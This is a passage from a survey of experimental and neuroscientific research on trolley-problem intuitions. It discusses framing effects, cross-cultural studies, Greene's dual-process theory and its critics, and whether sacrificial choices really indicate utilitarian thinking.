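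Some reported effects did not appear in later tests. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used Williams's story about Jim, who can save a group of captives by shooting one. Among laypeople, 53 percent said Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19 percent said so when the story put "you" in his place. Among philosophers, the share rose from 9 to 36 percent. Horvath and Wiegmann tested for a difference of this kind with a larger sample, found none in either group, and think the effect probably does not exist.

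### Answers across countries

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 70,000 responses to Switch, Loop and Footbridge in ten languages. In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in Switch and least acceptable in Footbridge, but the share who accepted it varied a good deal. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones, and a similar study in 45 countries, apparently the one Bence Bago and colleagues published in 2022, had broadly consistent results. Awad and colleagues also found that acceptance was strongly associated with relational mobility, roughly how easily people can replace their friends and partners. Where replacing them is difficult, people tend to reject the sacrifice.

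So people in all these countries rank the cases the same way, but the majority verdict on a case may differ between countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* puts the usual rate of acceptance for Footbridge at about half, well above the rate in Greene's experiments, and reports high acceptance of sacrificial choices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. In Bourget and Chalmers's follow-up survey, only 22 percent of professional philosophers were willing to push. A philosopher who writes that "we" all reject pushing the heavy man therefore describes some groups much better than others. It is far safer to claim that people find pushing worse than throwing the switch.

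Awad and colleagues suggest that the shared ranking comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* points out that they have no direct evidence for this. For example, every society might teach its children not to push people off high places, and that shared norm could also explain the ranking.

### How much instability discredits a verdict

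Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions are unreliable where they are subject to framing effects, so people who know about these effects should not rely on such intuitions without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that their reliability depends on how large the effects are. If 90 percent of people approve of an act under one description and 20 percent under another, about 70 percent of the verdicts depend on the description and should not be trusted. But across the studies she reviewed, an average of about 80 percent of verdicts would have been the same under either framing. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable chance of error was 45 percent.

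A stable verdict can still be wrong. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94 percent of participants accepted turning the trolley when the cases were presented in one order, and 78 percent did in the other. On average, 86 percent of these verdicts were correct if turning the trolley is acceptable, and 14 percent were correct if it is not. The order effect is the same size either way, so it does not show whether turning the trolley is acceptable.

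The difference between two groups can also understate how many people are affected. If reading Footbridge first turns 30 people in 100 against throwing the switch and 10 others in favour of it, the groups will differ by only 20 points, although the order changed 40 people's answers. Several influences may also act at once. If three independent influences each determine a fifth of verdicts, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) are unaffected by any of them. Demaree-Cotton raised this possibility herself but knew of no experiments that had tested it.

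Even so, an order effect of the usual size makes a verdict only slightly weaker as evidence. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 0.8 and 0.4, a verdict against pushing doubles the odds that pushing is wrong. If order decides a fifth of verdicts, half in each direction, the probabilities become 0.74 and 0.42, and the verdict multiplies the odds by 1.76. If order decided 70 percent of verdicts, the verdict would multiply the odds by only 1.26. This calculation understates the problem for Loop, where opinion is so evenly divided that a shift of 22 points reverses the majority.

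Joshua May also argues that framing effects are too small and too rare to undermine moral beliefs. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that the effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if he were right about their size. One reason is that people cannot tell whether they are affected, as the philosophers with supposedly stable opinions found. Most of the experiments also compare different people, so they cannot show whether everyone is swayed occasionally or a minority is swayed nearly always. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, notes that researchers had rarely checked whether a person's moral judgments stay the same over time.

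Demaree-Cotton expects framing effects to be weaker for ordinary moral questions, on which people have firmer views. That is plausible for torture, but one study in her review found that order affected people's judgments of a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of those who first read about him selling to a stranger, 88 percent thought it worse to deceive a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who first read about him selling to a friend.

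Approval of throwing the switch, which consequentialists share, is the verdict that varies most, while condemnation of pushing hardly varies. This pattern does not favour consequentialism. Nor does it show that people see clearly that pushing is wrong, as a deontologist might argue, because people can share a stable mistake. People everywhere see the moon as larger near the horizon, even after they learn that it is not. Agreement across 42 countries makes it unlikely that the ranking of Switch above Footbridge is a local prejudice, but to rule out a shared mistake one would have to know what produces the ranking.

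## The argument that deontological intuitions are less reliable

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the philosopher and neuroscientist Joshua Greene proposes that people rank Switch above Footbridge because the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, while the thought of throwing a switch does not. According to his dual-process theory of moral judgment, quick emotional reactions drive most deontological verdicts, such as refusing to push, and slower, controlled reasoning drives most consequentialist ones. The two compete when they favour different answers. Greene applies these labels to answers, whatever the person's reasons or theory, so Thomson's approval of turning the trolley counts as "characteristically consequentialist". Greene and Peter Singer have both argued that if the theory is right, deontological intuitions deserve less trust than consequentialist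 ones.

### The brain-imaging studies

In 2001 Greene and colleagues ran two experiments, each with nine people in a brain scanner. Berker (2009) describes the design in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. Each person read between 53 and 61 short problems, with up to 46 seconds for each, and pressed a button to say whether a proposed act was "appropriate". Some problems had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to steer a harvesting machine towards ten bushels of turnips or twenty.

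Scanner data are too noisy for a comparison of just two stories, so the researchers sorted the moral problems into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A problem was personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat. Footbridge is therefore personal, and steering a trolley is impersonal. Personal problems produced more activity in regions that the researchers associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal problems produced more activity in regions associated with working memory, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People also took longer to approve of a personal harm (6.8 seconds on average) than to reject one (5.0 seconds), as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

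The response times were misleading because some of the personal problems were hardly dilemmas. In one, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. In another, a husband considers hiring a man to rape his wife so that she will appreciate him when he comforts her. Almost everyone rejected these acts at once, which lowered the average time for rejections. Suppose that people took 6.8 seconds over the real dilemmas, whichever answer they gave, and 3.2 seconds to reject the murder or the rape. If half of all rejections were of the murder or the rape, rejections would average 5.0 seconds, and approval would seem slower than rejection even though the two took equally long in the real dilemmas.

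When Greene's group left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and also found that the prediction failed. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a work in progress, Greene accepts that the response times do not support his theory but rejects Berker's description of the original test as statistically invalid.

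The brain scans also have problems. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 study compared types of story, not people who gave different answers to the same story. Stories about pushing people may well be more upsetting to read, but that would not prove that being upset makes readers say no. Greene and colleagues did compare answers in a 2004 study of 41 people. When people approved of a personal harm that served a greater good, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active, which fits the theory, but so was the posterior cingulate, one of the supposedly emotional regions.

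A later experiment by Guy Kahane and colleagues included cases in which the consequentialist answer is the intuitive one. *Unequal Vividness and Double Effect* (Sinhababu 2013) reports their finding that the brain activity Greene had linked to consequentialist answers went with counterintuitive answers, whether consequentialist or deontological. Perhaps the activity reflected the effort of going against an intuition, which deontologists sometimes have to make too.

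### Distraction and brain damage

Greene and colleagues tried again in 2008 without the defective problems. Some participants did a second, mentally demanding task while they answered. This slowed them down when they approved of the sacrifice but not when they rejected it, which suggests that approving takes more deliberate thought. However, the extra task did not make approval less common. Greene's group suggested that people had persisted despite the distraction. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this makes sense only if people knew in advance which answer they wanted to reach. Greene answers that failing to find a second effect does not cancel the first. That is fair, but if reasoning has to overcome an emotional reaction, one would expect distracted people to give in to the reaction more often.

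The evidence from brain damage is better. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who had weak physical responses to emotional stimuli but an average IQ of 106. These patients approved of harms like the one in Footbridge more often than other people did. In a 2005 study by Mario Mendez and colleagues, patients with a dementia that blunts emotion were three times as likely as others to accept pushing the man. So emotion probably helps explain why most people refuse. Berker adds that many patients with this sort of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which is a problem for anyone who recommends that the rest of us disregard the same emotional responses.

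### Personal force

The 2001 definition of a "personal" harm also failed. In one version of Kamm's turntable case, the turntable hits and kills someone as it swings the five to safety. That harm is personal by the definition, yet Kamm judges it permissible. Greene conceded the point, and in 2009 he and his colleagues published experiments designed to isolate what people were reacting to. They gave separate groups different versions of Footbridge and asked whether the act was morally acceptable.

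| How the man comes to fall | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| The agent, standing near him, opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
| The agent opens the trapdoor from somewhere else | 63% |

People's judgments depended on whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force that moved the man, which Greene calls personal force. Touching the man made almost no difference, and neither did distance. Participants also reported what they thought would really happen, since some might have doubted that the man's body would stop the trolley. Allowing for these doubts reduced the gap between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10 percent.

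Personal force cannot be the whole explanation, because more than a third of people still objected to the trapdoor case, in which nobody pushes anyone. Greene's group also found that people care whether a victim's death is a means or a side effect, which is the distinction in the doctrine of double effect.

### The argument from irrelevant factors

Berker reconstructs the main argument that Greene and Singer offer:

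1. The emotional reactions behind deontological verdicts respond to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So these reactions respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

Greene would say only that deontological verdicts are less reliable. He and Singer support the argument with an evolutionary account. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where they could hurt each other only by means such as hitting, pushing and strangling, so they developed a strong aversion to that kind of violence. Singer sees no moral importance in whether someone kills by a method that existed a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

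Berker doubts the first premise because nobody has an adequate account of what triggers deontological reactions. Whether the second premise is plausible depends on that account. Few people would defend a moral difference between hands and switches, but many would defend one between using a man and redirecting a threat. Berker also denies that the conclusion follows. Deontologists can say that consequentialist thinking ignores things that matter, such as that the six men are separate people and that the survivors' gain does not compensate the man who dies. This would return the two sides to their old disagreement about what matters morally.

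His main objection is that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which is just as good without the word "emotional" in its first premise. The argument depends on the moral judgment that personal harm is no worse than impersonal harm, and that judgment did not come from brain scans. The alternative is to rely on the brain data themselves and argue that a verdict is suspect because emotion caused it. But emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters, and one would have to know the correct moral answers before calling them unreliable shortcuts. Greene and Singer must therefore choose between a bad inference from the neuroscience and a better argument that does not need it.

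Greene replies with an example about juries. Researchers have found that the defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. If race ought to make no difference, then some of these decisions are unfair. That premise did not come from research, but we could not have learned that race affects juries just by thinking about fairness. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that muscular force is irrelevant in itself, but it took an experiment to show that it influences their judgments.

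Greene seems right about psychology and Berker about neuroscience. The experiments on personal force used questionnaires, and their result would matter just as much if nobody had scanned a brain. Greene largely accepts this. He says that brain data help support the dual-process theory but are not essential to it, and that the argument was never really about neuroscience.

The result also supports consequentialism less than Greene suggests. If personal force is irrelevant, people should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but that could mean approving of both or condemning both. A deontologist might say that the switch makes it too easy to forget that one is killing a man. Greene argues that the inconsistency cannot come from consequentialist reasoning, which depends only on the number of deaths, because that number is the same in all four versions. But an absolute ban on using people would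 also give the same answer in all four.

The invented probabilities used earlier, 0.8 and 0.4, illustrate how much personal force weakens the evidence. Suppose that a third of people would condemn any act that involves shoving someone, right or wrong, and that the rest judge as before. The probability that someone condemns pushing in Footbridge rises to 0.87 if pushing is wrong and 0.6 if it is right, so a verdict against pushing multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 1.44 instead of 2. A verdict against opening the trapdoor still doubles the odds that opening it is wrong. A deontologist who thinks the two acts are morally alike can therefore rely on the trapdoor verdict instead.

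### Automatic reactions and unfamiliar problems

Greene acknowledges that deontological thinking might be broadly right and only imperfectly reflected in our intuitions, so he also makes a more general argument, in which he compares the moral brain to a camera. A camera's automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", are based on what earlier photographers learned by trial and error. They are quick and work well for ordinary pictures, but they are inflexible. Manual mode is slow but can handle anything, so it is better for a new kind of picture. Greene likens gut reactions to the automatic settings and conscious reasoning to manual mode. Gut reactions come from genes, culture and personal experience, so they should work well only on problems that we, our culture or our ancestors have had enough practice with.

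Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, applies this to moral theory. The argument has three premises:

1. On unfamiliar problems, we should rely less on automatic reactions and more on deliberate reasoning.
2. Many moral problems, including trolley cases, are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic reactions mainly support deontological verdicts, while deliberate reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.

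It follows that we should give more weight to consequentialist verdicts on such problems. This version avoids Berker's dilemma more successfully because it doesn't require deciding whether pushing is morally relevant. The dual-process theory is also essential to it, as the third premise.

*Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) challenges the second premise. Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience", and Dale asks how much experience is adequate. Greene's example is learning to drive, but a learner has usually spent years as a passenger and relies on inherited abilities such as tracking moving objects. Nearly every decision combines old elements in a somewhat new way, so the definition needs a threshold, and Dale argues that nobody can supply one. Measuring activity in the brain's reasoning regions would not help,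 since most of the regions on Greene's lists take part in both emotion and reasoning. Experience also varies from person to person, so climate change may be unfamiliar to most people but not to a daughter of climate scientists.

Greene suggests that a problem is likely to be unfamiliar if it arose recently or if people disagree about it even when they agree on the facts. Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems too.

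The concept of an unfamiliar problem is vague, but it has clear cases, such as global warming, which our ancestors had no experience of. Footbridge is not a clear case. According to Dale, Greene counts personal violence among humanity's "age-old" problems, and his evolutionary story explains the aversion to pushing by our ancestors' long experience of violence. If experience makes automatic reactions trustworthy, this aversion should be among the more trustworthy ones. Greene could plausibly reply that the unfamiliar element is the certainty that violence will save five lives. But then that stipulation would be what makes our reactions untrustworthy, and they might still serve us well when someone proposes a killing in real life.

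Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects to Greene's claim that deontological philosophers are only rationalizing their gut reactions. Greene makes this claim even though these philosophers obviously reason a great deal and so might seem to be in manual mode. Part of Greene's evidence is the order effect on philosophers' support for double effect, which the follow-up study did not reproduce.

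Lott notices that Greene has changed what he means by rationalization. Greene used to compare the deontologist to Alice, who says she likes men for their wit and kindness but in fact likes every man over six foot four and nobody shorter, so she is wrong about her own reasons. Greene's group then found that people do respond to whether a victim is used as a means. Deontologists had been giving this as one of their reasons, so the comparison with Alice no longer fit. Greene then objected instead that deontologists have no support for the doctrine of double effect except the intuitions it summarizes.

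Lott replies that they do. Quinn defended his version of the doctrine by arguing that someone who uses a victim treats the victim as material for purposes the victim does not share, which is especially inappropriate among free and equal people. If a defence like this succeeds, the doctrine is justified whichever part of the brain it came from. We should doubt the doctrine if every such defence fails, even if we know nothing about the brain. Lott concludes that the dual-process theory is irrelevant either way, though he grants that it is worth knowing that factors such as personal force influence us without our noticing.

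This goes too far, because a defence can also succeed in part. Many readers will find Quinn's ideal attractive without being sure that it justifies letting five people die. For them, double effect gains extra support from matching their reactions to cases, and how much depends on where those reactions come from. Lott's point works better against the claim that deontology is nothing but rationalization.

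### Unequal vividness

Sinhababu agrees with Berker about the earlier arguments and tries to build a better one against double effect alone. He claims that we imagine what we intend more vividly than what we merely foresee. When he drives to the shop, he pictures the car getting there and hardly thinks about the noise it will make. Vivid images arouse stronger emotions, and stronger negative emotions make an act seem worse. Someone who imagines pushing the heavy man has to picture the trolley hitting him, because that is part of the plan, while someone who imagines throwing the switch doesn't have to picture it hitting the workman.

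Sinhababu cites an experiment by Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues on cases of intentional harm. More colourful descriptions raised the share of people who called the act wrong from 63 to 88 percent, and lowered the share who would do it from 40 to 13 percent.

He then argues that we usually make mistakes when a difference in vividness decides what we do. A recovering alcoholic drinks because the whisky is in front of him and the relapse is far away. A football player hits an opponent who taunts him, and his team is penalized. If the same process makes double effect appealing, the doctrine is probably a mistake too. The remedy would be to imagine the deaths of the five as vividly as the death of the one.

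Berker had said that for an argument from neuroscience to succeed, researchers would have to find that a moral intuition comes from the same process as some obvious error in mathematics or logic. Sinhababu's argument has nearly this form, but the errors it cites involve drinking and brawling. It needs no premise about whether intentions matter morally, only the claim that a certain process misleads people in cases we can check. Berker would still say that once we see the shared confusion, the brain data have served only as a hint. Sinhababu answers that such data may be the best way to settle disagreements about which process produces an intuition.

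The comparison with the alcoholic is the weak point. We know he is making a mistake partly because he would have calmly decided, the day before the party, not to drink. People who condemn pushing do not generally change their minds when they calm down, and some philosophers have defended double effect after decades of reflection. The experiment on colourful descriptions also did not test the remedy. A test would have to describe all six deaths in equal detail and see whether people still distinguished Footbridge from Switch. Even if they did not, Foot's ranking of duties would be unaffected, since it does not depend on what anyone intends.

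### Whether more lives matter more

An argument against deontological intuitions may go too far if it also discredits the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, and the appeal to evolution plainly risks this. Singer has said that consequentialist intuitions do not seem to be a product of our evolutionary past, but Berker finds that hard to believe. A group whose members preferred to save five relatives rather than one would presumably have left more descendants. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful evolutionary arguments, but these would undermine far more than deontology. Joyce concludes that all moral judgments are unjustified, and Street concludes that all value judgments would be unjustified if values existed independently of us.

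Greene replies that counting lives is not intuitive in the psychologist's sense of coming from a process that the person cannot observe. People who approve of turning the trolley can always say why, whereas people often follow double effect without being able to state it. In an experiment he ran with Joe Paxton, people made more consequentialist judgments just after doing tricky mathematical problems designed to make them distrust their first answers.

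This explains how people use the number of lives at stake to reach a verdict, but not why they think that number matters. Most people believe it does without inferring this from anything else. Greene suspects that consequentialist judgments also have some emotional basis, but that the emotions behind them work like a currency to be added up rather than like an alarm. Berker objects that the only evidence for this contrast seems to be how the cases feel to Greene.

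The other arguments do less to undermine the belief that more lives matter more. Nobody has shown that it depends on something as trivial as muscular force, and imagining all six deaths equally vividly would probably strengthen it. It is also very familiar, so a rule against trusting gut reactions to new problems gives little reason to drop it. But deontologists hold this belief too, as Foot's case of the scarce drug shows. Greene himself distinguishes consequentialist thinking, which nearly everyone accepts as one part of morality, from consequentialism, the claim that only consequences ultimately matter. Even if none of these arguments undermines the belief about numbers, that need not make consequentialism any more likely.

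## Whether a sacrificial choice shows consequentialist thinking

Psychologists often label people by their answers to sacrificial dilemmas, calling those who would push the heavy man utilitarians and those who refuse deontologists. They then compare the two groups' personalities, reasoning or brain activity. These comparisons bear on the moral theories only if the labels match how people decide. If many people choose to push only because they mind killing less than others do, evidence that they decide badly would not count against consequentialism.

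Classifying people by whether they would push the man off the footbridge can misidentify both consequentialists and deontologists, since a two-level consequentialist may refuse to push and a deontologist with a low threshold may push.

### Callousness and concern for the greater good

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) asked 208 students whether they would make the sacrifice in 14 dilemmas, including Switch, Footbridge and Transplant. The students also filled in three personality scales. The first used items like "I like to see fist-fights" to measure psychopathic traits such as callousness and thrill-seeking, which ordinary people have to varying degrees. The second measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to others, and the third measured how meaningless they found life.

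Students who scored higher on any of the scales were more willing to make the sacrifice. The correlations were 0.38 for psychopathy, 0.35 for Machiavellianism and 0.21 for meaninglessness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.38 is substantial for a personality trait, but it accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in people's answers.

Bartels and Pizarro criticized psychologists who treat the sacrificial choice as correct and refusal as a bias. By that standard, callous and manipulative people would make the fewest moral errors. The researchers argued that the dilemmas cannot distinguish people who care about the five from people who do not much mind killing the one. Someone who liked the idea of pushing a person off a bridge would give the same answer as a utilitarian. Bartels and Pizarro did not conclude that utilitarianism is false or that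 most utilitarians are callous.

In nine of the 14 dilemmas, self-interest also favors the sacrifice, because the person deciding is among those who will die without it. For example, someone hiding from soldiers must smother a crying baby or be found. The average correlation with psychopathy is 0.27 in those nine dilemmas and 0.15 in the other five. For Machiavellianism, the averages are 0.27 and 0.09. We would expect this pattern if some people were mainly saving themselves, though the two sets of dilemmas also differ in other ways.

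In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014) tested whether people who make "utilitarian" choices in these dilemmas show impartial concern for others. Utilitarians count a stranger's welfare equally with their own, so people with utilitarian leanings should be more willing than others to help distant strangers. In four online studies, the researchers compared Americans' answers to Footbridge and similar dilemmas with their attitudes on other matters.

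| Study | People | What the researchers compared with sacrificial choices | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Tolerance of dishonesty in business | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Amount of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | −0.12 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all of humanity | −0.10 |
| 3 | 190 | Belief in strong duties to poor foreigners and future generations | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | Putting the greater good before oneself, one's family or one's country | About 0 |

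The business questions in Study 1 concerned acts such as an executive padding his expense account by $3,000 a year. People who accepted sacrifices were more lenient about such acts, and psychopathy explained only part of the link. In Study 2, people who accepted sacrifices also agreed more often that an action is irrational unless it serves one's own interests. Participants endorsed a sacrifice more often when it would save their own lives as well as other people's.

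A defender of the usual labels could object that a utilitarian might also be relaxed about business rules or doubt that foreign aid works. Study 4 addressed the second objection by stating which option would do more good. For example, someone could save either his mother or a person about to negotiate peace. Willingness to sacrifice a stranger still did not predict willingness to put the greater good first, and neither kind of judgment predicted how much of a real one-dollar bonus people gave away.

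The evidence that people who make sacrificial choices are *less* altruistic is weak. The correlation between these choices and imaginary donations accounts for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation, and it was no longer significant once Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy. In Study 3, psychopathy did not predict answers to the dilemmas. The lack of a positive relationship is more informative, because it held across several measures of impartial concern. It counts against the idea that these people have a generally utilitarian outlook. It is less informative about how they decided in Footbridge, since someone could decide that case by counting lives and still refuse to give money to strangers.

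### Ordinary morality also counts lives

In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that we can explain sacrificial choices without mentioning utilitarianism. Most people already think that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and that an emergency can justify breaking a moral rule. Few would agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie to prevent a murder. Kahane expects that most people would push a man off a bridge to save a thousand others. Those who would do it to save five may accept the same rule against killing as everyone else, but think that saving fewer lives is enough to override it.

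On this view, people who push still accept the rule against harming people directly, but they weigh it against the harm they could prevent. Kahane's evidence is that very few participants make the sacrificial choice in every dilemma. Most accept some sacrifices and refuse others, which would be hard to explain if they had abandoned the rule.

Even rejecting the rule would not by itself make someone a utilitarian. Libertarians reject some rules about fairness, and socialists reject some about property, but a utilitarian thinks no rule should stand in the way of the best outcome. An egoist also thinks no rule should stand in the way of the outcome that is best for himself.

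A utilitarian must also maximize welfare, so she should kill one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one. Kahane doubts that more than a handful of participants would agree, but he doesn't report a test of this, though it would be easy to run. A utilitarian must also regard the sacrifice as required, whereas many experimenters ask only whether it is acceptable.

Kahane adds that the effort Greene associates with consequentialist answers probably comes from weighing a duty not to harm against a duty to rescue. Working out that five is more than one can hardly take much effort, and Footbridge is not a dilemma for a committed utilitarian. This explanation seems plausible, but Greene could still investigate why people who weigh the duties and decide to push give the number of lives more weight than people who refuse.

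### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

An ordinary dilemma forces people to choose one side, so a sacrificial choice could come from strong concern for the five or weak concern about killing the one. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, estimated these concerns separately using a method called process dissociation, which requires two kinds of dilemma. In the usual, *incongruent* kind, the harm leads to the better outcome, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm favour different answers. In a *congruent* dilemma, the harm does more damage than it prevents, so both favour refusing. A congruent version of Footbridge might ask whether to push the man to save five people from sprained ankles.

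The model assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U. If they do not, aversion to harm decides it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. Writing R for the proportion of dilemmas in which someone rejects harm, this gives:

R(congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

R(incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first isolates U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) isolates D:

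U = R(congruent) − R(incongruent)

D = R(incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas. They are equally utilitarian by the usual scoring method, but Anna rejects harm in 80 percent of the congruent dilemmas and Ben in only 50 percent.

| | Rejects harm, incongruent | Rejects harm, congruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
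| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Anna is much less willing to cause harm when it does no good overall, and U measures this difference. Ben's answers do not depend on the outcome. Anna also has the higher D, even though she accepts as many sacrifices as Ben, because she usually refuses when outcomes do not decide her answer.

Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered only U, while encouraging empathy raised only D. This is some evidence that the two numbers reflect different processes. It may also explain why effects are hard to find in ordinary dilemmas, where anything that strengthens both tendencies has opposing effects on the choice that partly cancel out.

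### The reply to Kahane

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, applied this method to the findings about callous people. They reproduced many of Kahane's results when they scored the dilemmas in the usual way, but when they estimated U and D separately, antisocial traits were associated with a lower D but not with a higher U.

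A made-up example shows how this can happen. Carl, who is callous, rejects harm in 20 percent of incongruent dilemmas and 40 percent of congruent ones. Dora, who is conscientious, rejects it in 60 and 90 percent. Carl therefore makes the sacrificial choice in 80 percent of incongruent dilemmas, and Dora in 40 percent. Yet Carl is less responsive to outcomes, since his U is 0.20 and Dora's is 0.30. They differ much more in D, which is 0.25 for Carl and 0.86 for Dora.

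In his debate with Kahane in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway says that people with antisocial traits also score somewhat lower on U. He thinks they will cause harm "for the flimsiest reason" that gives them an excuse. People who care a great deal about being moral tend to score high on both U and D, so they are the ones who face a real dilemma. Most of these patterns disappear when researchers look only at ordinary sacrificial choices.

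Callous people care no more about outcomes than anyone else, so they are not evidence that concern for outcomes is a sham. This answers Kahane on one point, but it also confirms his complaint about the labels, because Carl would count as the more utilitarian of the two in most studies.

Conway and colleagues also report the study of 273 trained philosophers mentioned earlier, in which consequentialists were the most likely to endorse sacrifices. But it does not follow that a person who endorses a sacrifice is a consequentialist, and Conway calls that inference a non sequitur.

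Inferring consequentialism from a choice to push is especially unreliable where consequentialists are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen people are act-consequentialists, and that 18 of them would push, along with 294 (30 percent) of the other 980. Only about 6 percent of those who push would then be consequentialists, although consequentialists are three times as likely to push.

Part of the dispute is about what "utilitarian" means. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the motive or theory behind it. Under that definition, Kahane's results don't count against the label. But researchers who use this definition cannot treat the behaviour of people who make such judgments as evidence about how well utilitarians decide.

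### The CNI model and disagreements about the facts

Process dissociation also cannot distinguish a dislike of causing harm from a dislike of intervening, because in both kinds of dilemma causing harm means acting and refusing means doing nothing. In 2017 Gawronski, Conway and colleagues published the CNI model to separate the two. C is the probability that the person answers according to consequences. If they do not, N is the probability that they follow a moral norm. If they do neither, I is the probability that they choose inaction.

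Estimating C, N and I takes four versions of each story. In one set based on Transplant, a surgeon decides in some versions whether to kill a patient for his organs, and in others whether to stop another surgeon who is about to do so. The table shows how often someone would act if C were 0.3, N were 0.4 and I were 0.6.

| Possible act | Norm favours | Better outcome comes from | Would act |
|---|---|---|---|
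| Kill the patient | Not acting | Acting | 47% |
| Kill the patient | Not acting | Not acting | 17% |
| Stop the other surgeon | Acting | Acting | 75% |
| Stop the other surgeon | Acting | Not acting | 45% |

The first two rows differ only in the consequences, so C is the 30-point gap between them, or 0.3. The second and fourth rows differ only in the norm, and the gap between them is 28 points. This gap equals N multiplied by the 70 percent of occasions when consequences do not decide, so N is 0.4.

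Results from this model also suggest that callous people are not especially utilitarian. In a discussion on Minds Online, one of the model's developers reports that psychopaths were less sensitive than others to both consequences and norms, and more willing to act regardless of either. According to *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, the lower sensitivity to norms appears reliably, but the lower sensitivity to consequences appears only sometimes.

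In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) object to the CNI model's basic design. They argue that reluctance to act is part of deontology. A doctor who follows the maxim "first, do no harm" will tend to hold back whenever acting could hurt someone, and the model may record this as a mere preference for inaction. Utilitarians see no basic difference between an act and an omission, so a person who prefers a harmful omission departs from utilitarianism, whatever the explanation.

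This objection is right about some people. But others may hold back because they are timid or afraid of blame, without thinking that acting would be wrong. Researchers would need to ask people for their reasons to tell these cases apart.

Baron and Goodwin also doubt that reversing the act leaves everything else the same. The rule against killing a patient is surely stronger than the rule that one must stop a colleague from doing so. Stopping a colleague has further consequences, such as retaliation or damage to the hospital's chain of command. The colleague may also know something that the person intervening does not. An answer that counts as following a norm could therefore come from thinking about consequences.

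Baron and Goodwin's most damaging evidence concerns dilemmas in which norms and consequences favour the same answer. In one of the original CNI studies, about 30 percent of answers went against both. Baron and Goodwin suspected that participants had understood the stories differently from the researchers. They gave 100 people five stories, two of them from the original research, and asked which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. In the two original stories, 26 to 40 percent of answers went against both by the original researchers' classification, but only 4 to 9 percent did by the participants' own.

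In one story, participants must decide whether to give a student a medicine that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. Several of those who explained their thinking wanted to quarantine her or bring in specialists instead. If they refuse the medicine because they think quarantine would save everyone, the model counts them as insensitive to consequences even though they based their choice on consequences.

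Since participants chose an answer before they classified the options, some may have adjusted the classification to fit their answer. Baron and Goodwin think this happened in dilemmas where norms and consequences conflict. This could also have lowered the 4 to 9 percent figure, if people who had answered carelessly then classified the options to justify their answers.

According to *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, Gawronski and colleagues later reanalysed eight of their original studies and found that changing the norms and consequences had the intended effects in five of the six stories. The exception was a story about paying a ransom. This shows that participants understood most of the stories well enough for the averages to move in the right direction. It does not answer Baron and Goodwin's objection that some participants read the stories differently and so receive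 the wrong scores.

### Three assumptions behind the labels

Quinlan and Cohen argue that anyone who infers a way of thinking from an answer relies on three assumptions:

1. **Exclusivity:** people use only consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning, and never answer at random or in some other way.
2. **Prescription:** each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer, so that consequentialist reasoning, for instance, always favours the sacrifice.
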